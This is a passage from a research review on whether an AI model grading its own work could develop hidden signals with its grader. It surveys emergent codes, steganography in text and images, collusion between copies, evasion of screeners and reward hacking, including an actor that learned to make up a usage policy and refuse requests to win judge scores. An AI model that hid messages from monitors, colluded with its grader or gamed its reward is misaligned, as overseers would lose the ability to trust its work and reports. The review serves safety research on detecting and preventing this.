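The lucky win also affects state 1, where sending A now succeeds only one time in three because the receiver tends to answer A with act 2. Sending B still succeeds half the time, so the sender will tend to collect B balls in state 1, and the other half of the code follows from the first. The overall chance of winning has risen only from 50 to 51.4 per cent, but each win makes similar wins more likely.

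Argiento and colleagues proved that if the two states are equally likely, the share of rounds that the players win approaches 100 per cent with probability 1. Each of the two codes emerges half the time. The players could also "babble", choosing signals and acts at random, and neither could do better by changing alone. Chance is enough to get the players in this game out of babbling, and the proof shows that learning does not settle there. When a network grades its own actions, a signal that means "pass" starts with the same problem, because neither the actor nor the grader gains by adopting it alone.

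The guarantee depends on the states being equally likely. When one state is more common, simulations suggest that the receiver can learn to ignore the signal and always choose the act that suits that state.

### Networks that learn to signal

Neural networks can learn much richer codes. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Foerster, Assael and colleagues used a riddle about prisoners in separate cells. Each day, one randomly chosen prisoner visits a room with a light switch, their only means of communication. The prisoners all win if one of them correctly announces that everyone has visited the room, and all lose if the announcement is wrong.

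The experimenters compared two ways of learning. In the first, agents learned only from the reward. In the second, the gradient of the receiver's error also passed back through the channel during training, so the sender learned how each message should have differed. They tried both methods with separate networks and with one network that played every prisoner.

With three prisoners, all four versions learned to play optimally within 5,000 games. With four prisoners, separate networks trained on reward alone did no better than agents that couldn't communicate. Sharing weights sped up learning under both methods. In an earlier version of this work, *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks* (2016), agents without shared weights were essentially unable to learn the riddle even with three prisoners. A network that grades its own actions shares weights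 by definition, so it starts with the feature that helped most in that earlier work.

Reward alone failed on a harder task, in which two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to name the other's digit after exchanging one bit per step. With shared weights and a gradient through the channel, the agents developed a binary code for the digits. Foerster and colleagues explain the failure of reward alone with a smaller game in which the reward is +1 or −1. Until the receiver responds to messages, every message earns zero on average, so the sender has no reason to prefer one. The gradient does not average out this way because it also reflects what the receiver saw and did. The urn players begin at a similar standstill, but their game is so short that one lucky match can end the standstill.

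*Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026) shows another way that reward alone can fail. One network saw examples of a rule for transforming a coloured grid and sent eight symbols to a second network, which had to apply the rule to a new grid. When the networks trained on reward with all the rules at once, the sender drifted towards the same message for every rule. The receiver then learned to ignore the message, so the sender gained nothing by varying it.

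These pairs solved 2.3 per cent of new three-step transformations. Teaching the simplest rules first raised this to 15.8 per cent, and adding a reward for messages that depended on the examples raised it to 15.0 per cent. When gradients could pass through the channel, pairs solved between 18.4 and 19.3 per cent, whatever the order of teaching.

Capone repeated the experiment on a small scale with two copies of a language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Reward alone produced a collapsed code in all eight runs, and teaching the simplest rules first did not help here. With the added reward for informative messages, seven of eight saved versions had an informative code. They solved 6 to 8 per cent of the new transformations, compared with 1.3 per cent for a control.

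Even when reward training succeeded, it produced coarse codes. In one test, the sender used about 50 different messages for 239 families of rules. This seriously limits how well the codes can describe transformations, but a signal for the grader to pass an action has to convey only one thing.

### A message inside the product

The designers of these games gave the agents a channel for messages. A self-grader has no such channel, so any signal would have to be part of the work itself. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found a case of this in image networks, described in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*. Steganography means hiding a message in ordinary-looking content so that an observer does not notice it.

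CycleGAN is a method for translating between two kinds of image, such as aerial photographs and maps. One network, $F$, turns a photograph $x$ into a map, and a second, $G$, turns the map back into a photograph. Training pushes them to produce maps that another network, which has learned to recognise real maps, classifies as real. It also pushes them to make the rebuilt photograph match the original, which means making $\lVert G(F(x)) - x \rVert$ small.

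The designers hoped this second goal would make the map represent the photograph faithfully. But a map leaves out details such as roof colours and tree positions, so many photographs correspond to one map, and no network could rebuild the right photograph from the visible map alone.

After training on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps, the networks could rebuild photographs from maps almost perfectly, including details the maps did not appear to contain. In one example, a pattern of black dots on a white roof reappeared exactly, although the map showed the area as solid grey. Chu and colleagues increased the contrast of the maps and found variation in areas that had looked blank. Adding noise of about three brightness levels out of 256 to a map, too little for a person to see, changed the rebuilt photograph almost as much as any stronger noise could. JPEG compression also destroyed the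 reconstruction. The first network must therefore have learned to store the missing details in faint variations in the map.

The second network adapted too. During training, smaller and smaller changes to a map could make it produce a particular photograph. Chu and colleagues describe this as the second network cooperating with the first.

This is the closest early parallel to a network leaving a signal for itself. One stage makes a product, a later stage reads it and determines the reward, and an observer checks only whether the product looks normal. In the patch example, these correspond to the actor, the grader and a human reviewer. Training produced a hidden message in the maps, without anyone asking for one, because it rewarded the two stages jointly for something the visible product could not deliver.

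This case also differs from self-grading in important ways. $F$ and $G$ were separate networks, and the error passed directly from one to the other through the image. Most importantly, $G$ needed the hidden details because its task was to reproduce them, whereas a grader only needs to decide whether to pass the patch. Chu and colleagues proposed, but did not test, storing the missing information separately, such as in an extra image channel, so that $F$ would no longer need to hide it.

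### Private conventions in Hanabi

In the card game Hanabi, a pair of agents can do well with a code that fails with other partners. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees a partner's hand but not their own. Together they try to play cards of each colour in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. They can give a limited number of hints, each of which points out all the cards of one colour or number in the partner's hand.

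A hint that a card is green conveys a fact about the card, which researchers call grounded information. If the players only ever hint at cards that are safe to play, "green" also means "play this", but only by convention. In self-play, where an agent trains with copies of itself, a convention need not make sense to anyone else. Researchers expose such conventions with cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs.

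Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with a leading self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 points when paired with themselves and 2.52 when paired with one another. In one mismatched pair, an agent used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner read it as "play your second card".

Other-Play removes conventions that depend on arbitrary labels. For example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. They should both choose the tenth, because the other nine are indistinguishable and picking one of them gives a one-in-nine chance of matching, worth about 0.11 points on average. Self-play agents settle on one of the 1-point levers and then fail with partners who settled on another.

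Other-Play trains an agent to do well with a partner whose labels have been shuffled:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big],$$

where $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' strategies, $\phi$ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, and $J$ is the expected score. In Hanabi, $\phi$ shuffles the colours, so "blue means play your first card" no longer works. Some private conventions survive because they treat all colours alike. One agent still used any colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

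A year later, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, went further by controlling how agents interpret one another's moves. An agent learns the best strategy $\pi_1$ on the assumption that everyone played some fixed strategy $\pi_0$ up to now and will play $\pi_1$ from now on. The value of a position is

$$V(h) = \sum_{w} P(w \mid h, \pi_0)\; S(w, \pi_1),$$

where $h$ is what a player has seen so far and $w$ runs over the full histories of the game that could lie behind it. $P$ is the probability of each history if everyone had been following $\pi_0$, and $S$ is the score to expect from there if everyone now follows $\pi_1$. If $\pi_0$ is random play, a hint says nothing about the partner's intentions, so the agent relies only on grounded information. Repeating the process with $\pi_1$ in place of $\pi_0$ adds conventions one level at a time, and in theory every training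 run arrives at the same ones.

"Off-Belief Learning" compares self-play with its own training method in a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. They gain 10 points if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can switch on a light without losing points, or give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet. Agents trained by self-play used the light. When agents from different runs were paired, about half the pairs scored +10 and the rest −10, because some runs had learned that "on" meant dog and others that it meant cat. Agents trained with the first level of off-belief learning gave up the 5 points to show Bob the pet, and scored +5 with every partner.

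| Training method in Hanabi | Average score with itself | Average score with agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Other-Play with an added task of predicting which cards are playable | 24.06 | 22.07 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 |

The first three rows come from the 2020 study, whose agents also differed in network design, so their cross-play scores are not strictly comparable with the last two. Other-Play agents trained in the later study, with the same network design as that study's own agents, scored 21.77 with one another. The first-level agents show that Hanabi is mostly playable without conventions. Conventions add about three points at the fourth level.

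The 2020 experiment also included 20 people from a board-game club. They averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a strong self-play agent. That self-play agent had scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in the random numbers used in training. Cross-play with such similar partners had therefore missed most of the difficulty people had with it. A test that swaps graders to look for private conventions could miss them for the same reason if the substitute graders are too similar to the original.

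Researchers now apply these ideas to language models. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) has coding agents write Hanabi-playing programs that follow a published set of human conventions. The instructions include a warning that the program with the best self-play score may not be the best partner. The games in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) include a tiny version of Hanabi with two equally good conventions and a safe option for players who cannot tell which convention their partner uses.

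### Drift away from plain English

The networks in most of these games began without a language, whereas a language model already knows English and has less need to invent a code. Reward can still cause language drift, in which the model's use of English moves away from ordinary meaning.

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) connected two pretrained translation networks, one translating a sentence into an intermediate language and the other translating the result into the final language. When the pair was trained with reward, the intermediate text drifted far from its intended meaning. Tying the text to images helped preserve its meaning.

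The review *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) distinguishes structural, semantic and pragmatic drift. Suppose the coding agent adds the sentence "All edge cases handled" to its patches. Structural drift would make the sentence ungrammatical. Semantic drift would leave it grammatical, but it would no longer match the patch. Under pragmatic drift, people would read it as a claim about edge cases, while the grader would have learned to treat it as a reason to pass the patch.

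According to *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020), pragmatic drift is the most severe kind of language drift. It arises because the speaker and listener learn at the same time and adapt to each other. It is also the kind most relevant to a passing signal, because the text still looks normal. The same paper reduced drift by having a pretrained model write several candidate sentences and letting the reward affect only the choice among them. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (2020) alternated periods of reward training and imitation, and the agents kept more of their original language.

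A recent method has much the same structure as the image networks but uses English text in place of the map. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two modules built from a language model. One describes in English the model's internal activity at a given moment, and the other tries to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. Training rewards them jointly for an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic, where the work was done, reports that the descriptions also became more informative over training.

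The reconstruction score cannot show whether the descriptions mean what they appear to mean. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves this with a relabelling argument. Suppose the writer always swapped "approve" and "reject", and the reader always swapped them back. The reconstruction would be just as accurate, but a person reading the descriptions would understand the opposite of the truth.

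Denamganaï then looked for private conventions in two released pairs by swapping their readers. For the pair built on Qwen2.5-7B, the outside reader did no worse than the original. For the pair built on Gemma-3-12B, the original reader did better on some tests, which Denamganaï takes as evidence of a private convention. But the Gemma reader did at least as well as the Qwen reader on both sets of descriptions, so it may just be the better reader.

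The descriptions in both pairs were vague or wrong for all readers, including those who shared the writer's conventions, so private conventions were not the main problem. A language-model judge had to pick out a true account of a conversation from accounts with one or two false details. Using the descriptions, the judge closed only 12 per cent of the gap between its baseline and a perfect score for Qwen, and about 25 per cent for Gemma. Using the conversation itself, it closed 92 to 100 per cent.

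### Codes without further training

Since 2025, researchers have also studied whether language models can develop new codes during a conversation, without changes to their weights. In *From Signals to Structure* (2026), two agents running on gpt-5.4-mini play a version of Lewis's game with a restricted set of signals. The agents learn only through their memory of earlier rounds, and the type of memory affects the language they can invent.

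*Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) had models describe images so that a partner could identify the right one. When asked, the models developed language variants that could be more efficient than ordinary descriptions. Similar models could also develop covert protocols that outside observers found hard to interpret. *GlossoGen* (2026) studies how language changes in larger groups of cooperating agents.

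These experiments weaken the case that a code needs many rounds of training. *For Your Eyes Only* (Shirnin and Kudelya, 2026) reports that even isolated copies with no shared history can signal to each other. But in these games the agents know they have a partner, and the task rewards them for communicating with it. A grader is instructed to judge the work, so the experiments are better evidence that models can form a code than that self-grading would lead them to.

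### The patch-writing agent and the conditions for a code

The trained systems had several advantages that made a code easier to learn. The patch-writing agent has some of them.

| Condition | How the games or image networks met it | Does the patch-writing agent meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| A common payoff | Both sides gained from the same success | Yes, if the grade is the reward and training also adjusts the grading |
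| Information the receiver needs | The receiver could not see the state, the pet or its own cards | Usually not, because the grader can see the patch and gains by passing it anyway |
| Repeated trials | The same pair learned over many rounds | Yes, during training |
| A free channel | A light or a faint detail in a map cost nothing | Yes, because wording and layout leave many choices open |
| Gradients through both roles | In the most successful systems, the receiver's error told the sender how to change the message | Partly, because the roles share weights but ordinary training on written text gives the actor only a score |

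A frozen grader does not meet the first condition, so the two roles cannot develop a new convention together. A separate reward for accurate grading also weakens the common payoff, but only if it applies when the network grades its own work.

The main reason to doubt that simple self-grading would produce a code is that the grader doesn't need information from the actor. When the grade is the only reward, passing a patch earns the reward whatever the patch's quality. This is an extreme version of the unequal signalling game, in which the receiver ignores the signal and always makes the same choice. The actor may also have little to signal, since it often doesn't know that its patch is broken.

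Uneven audits can create the need, because they make authorship worth knowing. Take the earlier illustration, in which the network gains 1 by passing its own bad answer and loses 0.5 on average by passing someone else's, and a batch contains two bad answers from the network and eight from other authors. A harmless phrase appears in a share $u$ of the network's answers and a share $v$ of the others. If the grader passes every answer with the phrase and rejects the rest, its expected payoff is

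$$2u - 8(0.5)v = 2u - 4v,$$

which is positive whenever $u$ is more than twice $v$. If the phrase appears in 30 per cent of the network's answers and 10 per cent of the others, the payoff is $0.6 - 0.4 = +0.2$. The grader can therefore gain from responding to the phrase before the actor has changed anything. Once it does respond, answers with the phrase earn higher grades and training makes the phrase more common. At 90 per cent, the payoff reaches $+1.4$.

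In this example, an existing habit of style starts the code, as the first lucky draw does in the urn game. The calculation shows only that the incentive exists. Training might not find the phrase, or people might notice it as it spreads.

The lack of a gradient through the text is weaker protection than it may seem. Among Foerster and colleagues' agents, the closest match to this setup learned from reward alone with shared weights. It failed to learn a code for digits but solved the three-prisoner riddle, where each message was a single bit. The collapse that Capone found would not necessarily prevent a signal for a passing grade either. A sender that always produces the same message cannot describe different rules, but the message still identifies the sender if other authors rarely use it.

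## What hidden signalling language models have shown

Language models can hide a signal in ordinary-looking text for another copy of the same model to read, at least when instructed to. Training can also produce hidden messages that nobody requested, mainly where the experimenters penalised or blocked stating the message openly. Neither result shows that an actor has developed a signal for its own grader, which would have to respond to the signal while under instructions to judge the work.

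### Signals between isolated copies

Shirnin and Kudelya tested seven models from Google, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI in a game for two copies of the same model. The sender sees two words, is told which is the target, and writes a description of each. The receiver, which shares no context with the sender, reads both descriptions and has to name the target. Both copies receive the rules of the game, but neither receives a code or an example of one.

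The 300 word pairs came from published collections of words that people had rated for similarity or concreteness. A third were near-synonyms such as "creator" and "maker", a third abstract words and a third concrete words. The models played each pair twice, with the target switched the second time, and scored only if the receiver was right both times. Random guessing succeeds on $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = 25\%$ of pairs, and a receiver that always picks the first description scores zero.

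| Model | Told to avoid detectable signals, after screening | Told to avoid them, before screening | Free to signal in any way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.67% | 96.33% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.00% | 65.00% | 94.67% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.67% | 53.67% | 96.33% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 36.67% | 39.00% | 79.67% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 36.67% | 39.00% | 96.67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.33% | 24.00% | 98.33% |
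| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 4.67% | 8.67% | 69.00% |

The scores in the free version provide little evidence of hidden signalling, because many senders wrote outright that a description was the target. In the restricted version, the sender had to conceal its signal from an uninformed observer. GPT-4o-mini then screened the descriptions, and any trial it flagged counted as a failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro still succeeded on 91.67 per cent of pairs, the next model on 64 per cent, and the other five on fewer than 40 per cent.

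The screener stood in for a casual reader. It did not know the rules of the game and flagged only obvious markers, so the 91.67 per cent measures how often a signal got past a reader who was not looking for one. A reader who searched for signals might have caught many more, but Shirnin and Kudelya left that test to later work.

Each sender had a limit of 2,500 tokens (pieces of text, typically a little shorter than a word) for its reasoning and descriptions together. Unfinished descriptions counted as failures, so a model could score below chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro often used up the limit reconsidering how to conceal its signal, so its score may understate what its copies could do with a higher limit.

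Shirnin and Kudelya also paired three of the models with one another on 30 word pairs. Success after screening ranged from 40.00 to 83.33 per cent, against 100 per cent for copies of the same model. The gap is less informative than it looks because they had chosen word pairs on which all three models had already succeeded with their own copies, which fixed the same-model score at 100 per cent in advance. Still, all six mixed pairings scored above 25 per cent, so a developer who replaced the grader with another company's model might weaken a signal without removing it.

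On the same 30 pairs, the sender was asked to steer the receiver to the wrong word. With concealment required and screening applied, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on all 30, Qwen 3.6 Plus on 40 per cent and gpt-oss-120b on 23 per cent. This means that the receiver will follow a signal to a false answer, although steering it there is not really a new skill, since the sender could already point to either word.

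The most important limitation for self-grading is that the receiver's only task was to find the target. Shirnin and Kudelya saw no successful coordination in a few attempts with a receiver that had not been warned of a signal, but they did not test this systematically. A grader is in much the same position as the unwarned receiver, because it is told only to judge whether the patch works.

Copies can also reach the same choice without exchanging any message. In *More than Independent* (2026), several copies of a model took the same quiz, each with some of the answers in its private notes. They could edit a wiki, but two copies met there only if they chose the same page title, and the instructions never mentioned that the other quiz-takers were copies. Because the copies shared the same defaults, they could meet without being told where. Shared defaults could also give an actor and its own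 grader a starting point for a convention.

### Writers and readers fail separately

In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested separately how well models hide a message and how well they read one, because a combined score does not show which step failed. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote 7,200 answers to ordinary requests, each time with a short message to hide and a rule for hiding it. A program then tried to reconstruct each message from the text, and each model tried to read the messages hidden in its own answers.

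In 168 cases the program reconstructed a message the reading model had missed. In 706 answers it found the message in a form the instructions had not specified, and Gemini wrote 675 of these. When Tailor and colleagues gave the program 1,500 texts paired with unrelated messages, it found no matches, which suggests that it was not just picking up accidental patterns.

The models differed widely in how well they recovered hidden messages from the same texts. On one set of 158 texts, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude one. Gemini had written 153 of those texts, so some of its lead may come from reading its own work. Much of the other models' difficulty was in knowing where to look for the message. On a separate set of 72 texts, guidance on extracting the message raised Claude's score from 5 to 57 and GPT-5.4-mini's from 16 to 30.

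A correct answer can also mislead about how accurately a model decodes a hidden message. Tailor and colleagues altered one letter of the hidden message in 58 texts, and Gemini returned the original message 44 times and the altered one four times. When they replaced the whole message, Gemini returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. It was evidently reading the text, but probably correcting unlikely spellings to familiar words.

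These results make it risky to conclude that a text contains no signal just because an attempt to read one failed. The messages they cover were also several letters long, whereas a signal to pass an action would raise the actor's average reward even if the grader missed it half the time.

### Hiding a message and hiding a calculation

*Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* (Zolkowski et al., 2025) was an early survey of these abilities. According to *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026), the survey found that leading models could pass hidden messages but were much less capable of hidden reasoning, in which a model works something out inside text that appears to be about another subject. The best hidden-reasoning result was tracking one two-valued variable through a few changes, and Schulz and colleagues'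 attempt to replicate it suggests that even this was probably not hidden reasoning.

They found the same gap in their own training experiments, which used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to follow a hiding scheme it had been given. When the prompt supplied the values to hide, the model learned to encode them almost perfectly within about a hundred steps. When it had to calculate the values while hiding them, its accuracy was only 69 per cent after 760 steps, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

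The one exception was a packing puzzle whose solution leaves many arbitrary choices open, on which the model learned to hide its calculation with 100 per cent accuracy in about twenty steps. Schulz and colleagues point out that the records of agents at work contain many similarly arbitrary choices. Unlike the smaller model, the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B adopted the scheme described in its prompt even when the reward depended only on the final answer.

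They consider the overall result reassuring for developers who monitor a model by reading its reasoning. It is less reassuring about self-grading, where the actor doesn't have to calculate anything in secret. To send a passing signal, it needs only the easier skill of including a feature that the grader responds to.

One of their set-ups comes close to self-grading. The model designed its own scheme for hiding numbers in text and wrote a text with it, and the same model in a fresh context then tried to recover the numbers. The reward depended on the share recovered and was reduced if a separate monitor found the text suspicious. The model quickly learned to pass messages to itself. But the reader had a description of the scheme, which a grader would not have, and the training rewarded communication directly, whereas a grader's developers would be trying to reward good work.

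### Messages that nobody requested

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew and colleagues, 2024) studied hidden messages that arise as a means to another end. According to Schulz and colleagues, reinforcement learning against a monitor led models in that study to hide messages. Mathew and colleagues also tested models whose weights stayed fixed. *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in those tests, separate learner models read batches of labelled results and rewrote the acting agents' instructions, and that collusion emerged there too. In their own experiments, Dineen and colleagues found that some frontier agents formed covert channels using only shared feedback on success.

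In these cases, both sides benefited if the information got through, and there was an obstacle to sending it openly. A network that grades its own actions could face similar pressure to signal covertly if it is audited unevenly.

In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) rewarded models for correct answers and penalised words that their written reasoning would normally need. In one task, Qwen2.5-3B had to keep track of a coin through a series of flips without naming its sides. Training succeeded in one of three runs, in which the model replaced the banned words with substitutes and answered 98 per cent of the questions correctly.

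To test whether the substitutes affected the answers, Skaf and colleagues began the model's reasoning with the same substitute every time, regardless of how the coin had landed. Accuracy fell to about 55 per cent, barely better than guessing. Starting the reasoning with neutral text left accuracy at 98 per cent. The model therefore used its own substitutes to reach its answers.

In another task, a different model answered questions about what the characters in a story knew or believed, and it lost reward for writing certain names. It learned to avoid those names and generalised this habit, also replacing names that had never appeared in training.

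This case resembles self-grading because one network learned, from reward alone, both to write the substitute and to act on it. But the monitor only checked for a list of forbidden strings, and Schulz and colleagues object that the reasoning stayed legible rather than hidden in innocent text. The model also needed the information to answer correctly, whereas a grader can usually do without it.

### How training comes across a signal

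The two coin runs that failed had been tuned extensively. Training was faster when the prompt suggested a scheme or when Skaf and colleagues inserted successful examples into the training batches. Evidently, the model could learn a substitute much more easily than find one. Prompts can also supply a starting point by accident. In early runs of the story task, an instruction about the format of the final answer influenced how the model disguised the names.

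Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how often a model must stumble on a pattern before training takes it up. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths problems, with separate models as judges, some of which accept obvious non-answers. For each of 14 such patterns, they calculated

$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot \hat{p} \cdot \mathrm{FPR},$$

where $N$ is the number of answers in each training step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of answers in which the model produces the pattern, and FPR is the rate at which the judge accepts it as correct. Exposure is the number of undeserved rewards the pattern can expect per step at the start of training. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2 per cent of them and gets past the judge 60 per cent of the time has an exposure of about 3.1.

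On its own, the model produced one of the patterns only 19 times in 174,760 answers. Even a judge that accepted them all would give an exposure below 0.03. In three control runs with the most vulnerable judge, the model exploited no pattern in 300 steps, so Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned it to produce the patterns occasionally before reinforcement learning began. It then exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 33 main runs. The first pattern it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure, and it exploited no pattern in these runs with an exposure below 1.92.

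All 12 cases involved problems that the model usually got wrong. GRPO gives an undeserved pass more weight when few other answers in its group receive any reward.

The judges already accepted many of the non-answers, so these patterns were easier to reinforce through training than a secret mark would be. A stylistic habit would also be easier to reinforce than a secret mark. A phrase in 30 per cent of answers would appear about 77 times in a training step of 256 answers, and training would reinforce it if the grader passed those answers slightly more often than the rest of their group.

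A trick learned through reward training may be quite visible. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a separate judge built on Qwen3-4B. The actor learned to refuse requests, cite a usage policy it had made up, and declare the refusal appropriate. It learned this even though the researchers had added a rule to the judging instructions to prevent answers written to win high scores.

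The trained actor beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time in the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that GPT-4.1 judges. GPT-4.1 had played no part in the training, so the trick did not depend on a private convention with one judge. Anyone reading the answers would also have noticed the trick.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model can pick up another model's traits from data that seem unrelated to them, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the basic experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell a teacher model to love cats, have it continue sequences of numbers, and filter out everything except the numbers. After training on these sequences, a student model may name cats as its favourite animal, although it never saw the instruction.

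The effect occurs mainly between models with the same starting weights. A plausible reason is that the teacher's preference for cats slightly changes which numbers it writes, and the shared weights link those numbers to cats in the student too. Learning to write the numbers then also shifts the student towards cats. In a network with different weights, the numbers are not linked to cats in the same way.

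Nief and colleagues found that the effect was fragile. It appeared when they used LoRA, a training method that uses less compute because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect was usually strongest with an add-on of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

The transfer of a trait also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. After one Qwen model was trained on numbers from a teacher model that favoured wolves, it named wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13.0 per cent with an empty one. The figure before training was 8.9 per cent. Since the actor and grader usually have different instructions, a trait learned in one role might not appear in the other.

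These students learned by imitating the teacher's text, whereas a self-graded actor writes its own text and receives only a score. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether scores alone can pass on a preference. Their students, with one to two billion parameters, wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was the student's own starting model, made to prefer a particular animal by an added instruction or extra training. They compared each student with an otherwise identical one whose judge preferred a different animal.

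Kim and Choi found, at their strictest threshold, that the student's preferences had moved towards its judge's animal in 17 of 46 combinations of student, judge, text and animals. The shifts were small: a fairly typical one changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7 per cent, and few affected the answers the student gave. In two combinations, they removed only the part of the reward on which the judges differed, and the transfer disappeared.

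Each score was based on the probability the judge gave to the student's text, which is much more precise than a mark out of ten. But replacing the scores with rankings made no detectable difference in two combinations, so less precise grades may also be able to carry a preference.

The transfer depended on the judge's weights. Kim and Choi did not detect it in any combination with a judge from the other model family, or with larger judges, including one from the student's own family. These judges' scores reflected their preferred animal, but the judges favoured different strings, which did not affect the student in the same way.

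Kim and Choi then tried judges that favoured rude or harsh answers. Some students described themselves as slightly ruder or harsher after training, even though their training lists contained neither word. The largest shift in the choices implied by their scores was about one percentage point.

The main barrier to this kind of transfer is a difference in weights, which is missing in self-grading because one network both acts and grades. Freezing the grader wouldn't restore that barrier, since the judges that Kim and Choi gave an added instruction were also frozen copies of the starting model, much like a self-grader in a separate context with its own instructions. The grader could therefore pass on preferences that aren't in its rubric.

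This transfer shows that text can affect a network in ways that depend on the network's particular weights and have no visible connection to the text's subject. A developer who removed every suspicious word from the actor's output could leave such an effect in place. The transfer is still not a passing signal, because the trait moves from grader to actor, while a passing signal has to affect the grader, and because neither side gains from it.

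### The evidence on actors and their own graders

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have found a code that arose spontaneously between an actor and its own grader. Developers may have seen one in training runs they have not described.

Most self-grading experiments were unlikely to produce a hidden code. Africa and Ting showed that when the grade is the reward, always awarding the top grade beats honest grading, and no code could earn more than that. When the grade is not directly rewarded, persuasive errors and visible tricks can raise it without any cooperation from the grader. A code would become worthwhile only after something had made these simpler methods less rewarding.

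Few experiments would have detected a code if one had appeared. A rising pass rate looks the same whether the actor has become more persuasive or the grader has learned to respond to a mark. Zhou's comparison with unrelated graders helped separate these explanations but did not rule out a code.

The missing experiment would train one network as both actor and grader, reward it for high grades, and penalise false passes on other authors' work but not on its own. The grader's instructions would not mention signals. URPO checks the grader unevenly in this way but does not reward high grades. Until someone runs such an experiment at a reasonable scale, the lack of reported codes is only weak evidence that training would not produce them.

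## Rewarding the grader for finding faults

A network grading its own work usually loses nothing by passing bad work, and it gains if the grade is also the reward. A developer can change this by giving the grading role its own reward, which falls when it passes bad work. This counters ordinary leniency and should also counter a passing signal, because a grader that loses reward by approving a broken patch has no incentive to respond to the signal. The developer still needs a way to establish that a pass was false, and the methods differ mainly in what they use for this.

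### Three ways to reward a grader

The table compares three schemes, with illustrative rewards for each verdict.

| What the grader is rewarded for | Passes a working patch | Passes a broken patch | Rejects a broken patch | Rejects a working patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pass | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement with the truth | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Proven faults | 0 | 0 | 1 if it proves the fault | −c for a false accusation |

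A grader rewarded for passing patches does best by approving all of them. Rewarding correct verdicts instead removes that incentive, but the developer must know whether each patch used in training works. Approving patches without checking them can also still earn a high reward when most patches work, which is why Luo and colleagues' PROVE method penalises acceptance without the required evidence.

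A grader rewarded only for proven faults earns nothing by approving work blindly. The developer also only has to verify the faults that the grader alleges. Someone who could not review a whole patch may still be able to check the claim that one function crashes on an empty list.

The danger is that the grader will invent faults. If it expects an accusation to succeed with probability $q$, and a false accusation costs $c$, accusing pays when

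$$q - (1-q)c > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With no penalty, the grader should object to everything. With $c = 1$, it should object only when it puts the probability of a fault above 50 per cent, and with $c = 3$, only above 75 per cent. A high penalty therefore stops the grader from reporting real faults whose probability it puts below this threshold.

Because the actor and grader share weights, the developer also has to keep their rewards separate. Suppose the actor earns 1 when the grader passes its work, and the grader earns 1 when its verdict is correct. A false pass and a correct rejection then each earn a total of 1, so training on the total would not favor the correct rejection. If training credits the grader's text only with the grader's reward, the correct rejection earns 1 and the false pass earns 0.

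### Debate between two copies

The best-known way to reward fault-finding is debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed in *AI safety via debate*. Two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. In the patch example, one copy of the network would defend the patch while another attacked it. Irving and colleagues suggest using the same weights for both agents, so that neither is too strong for the other to refute.

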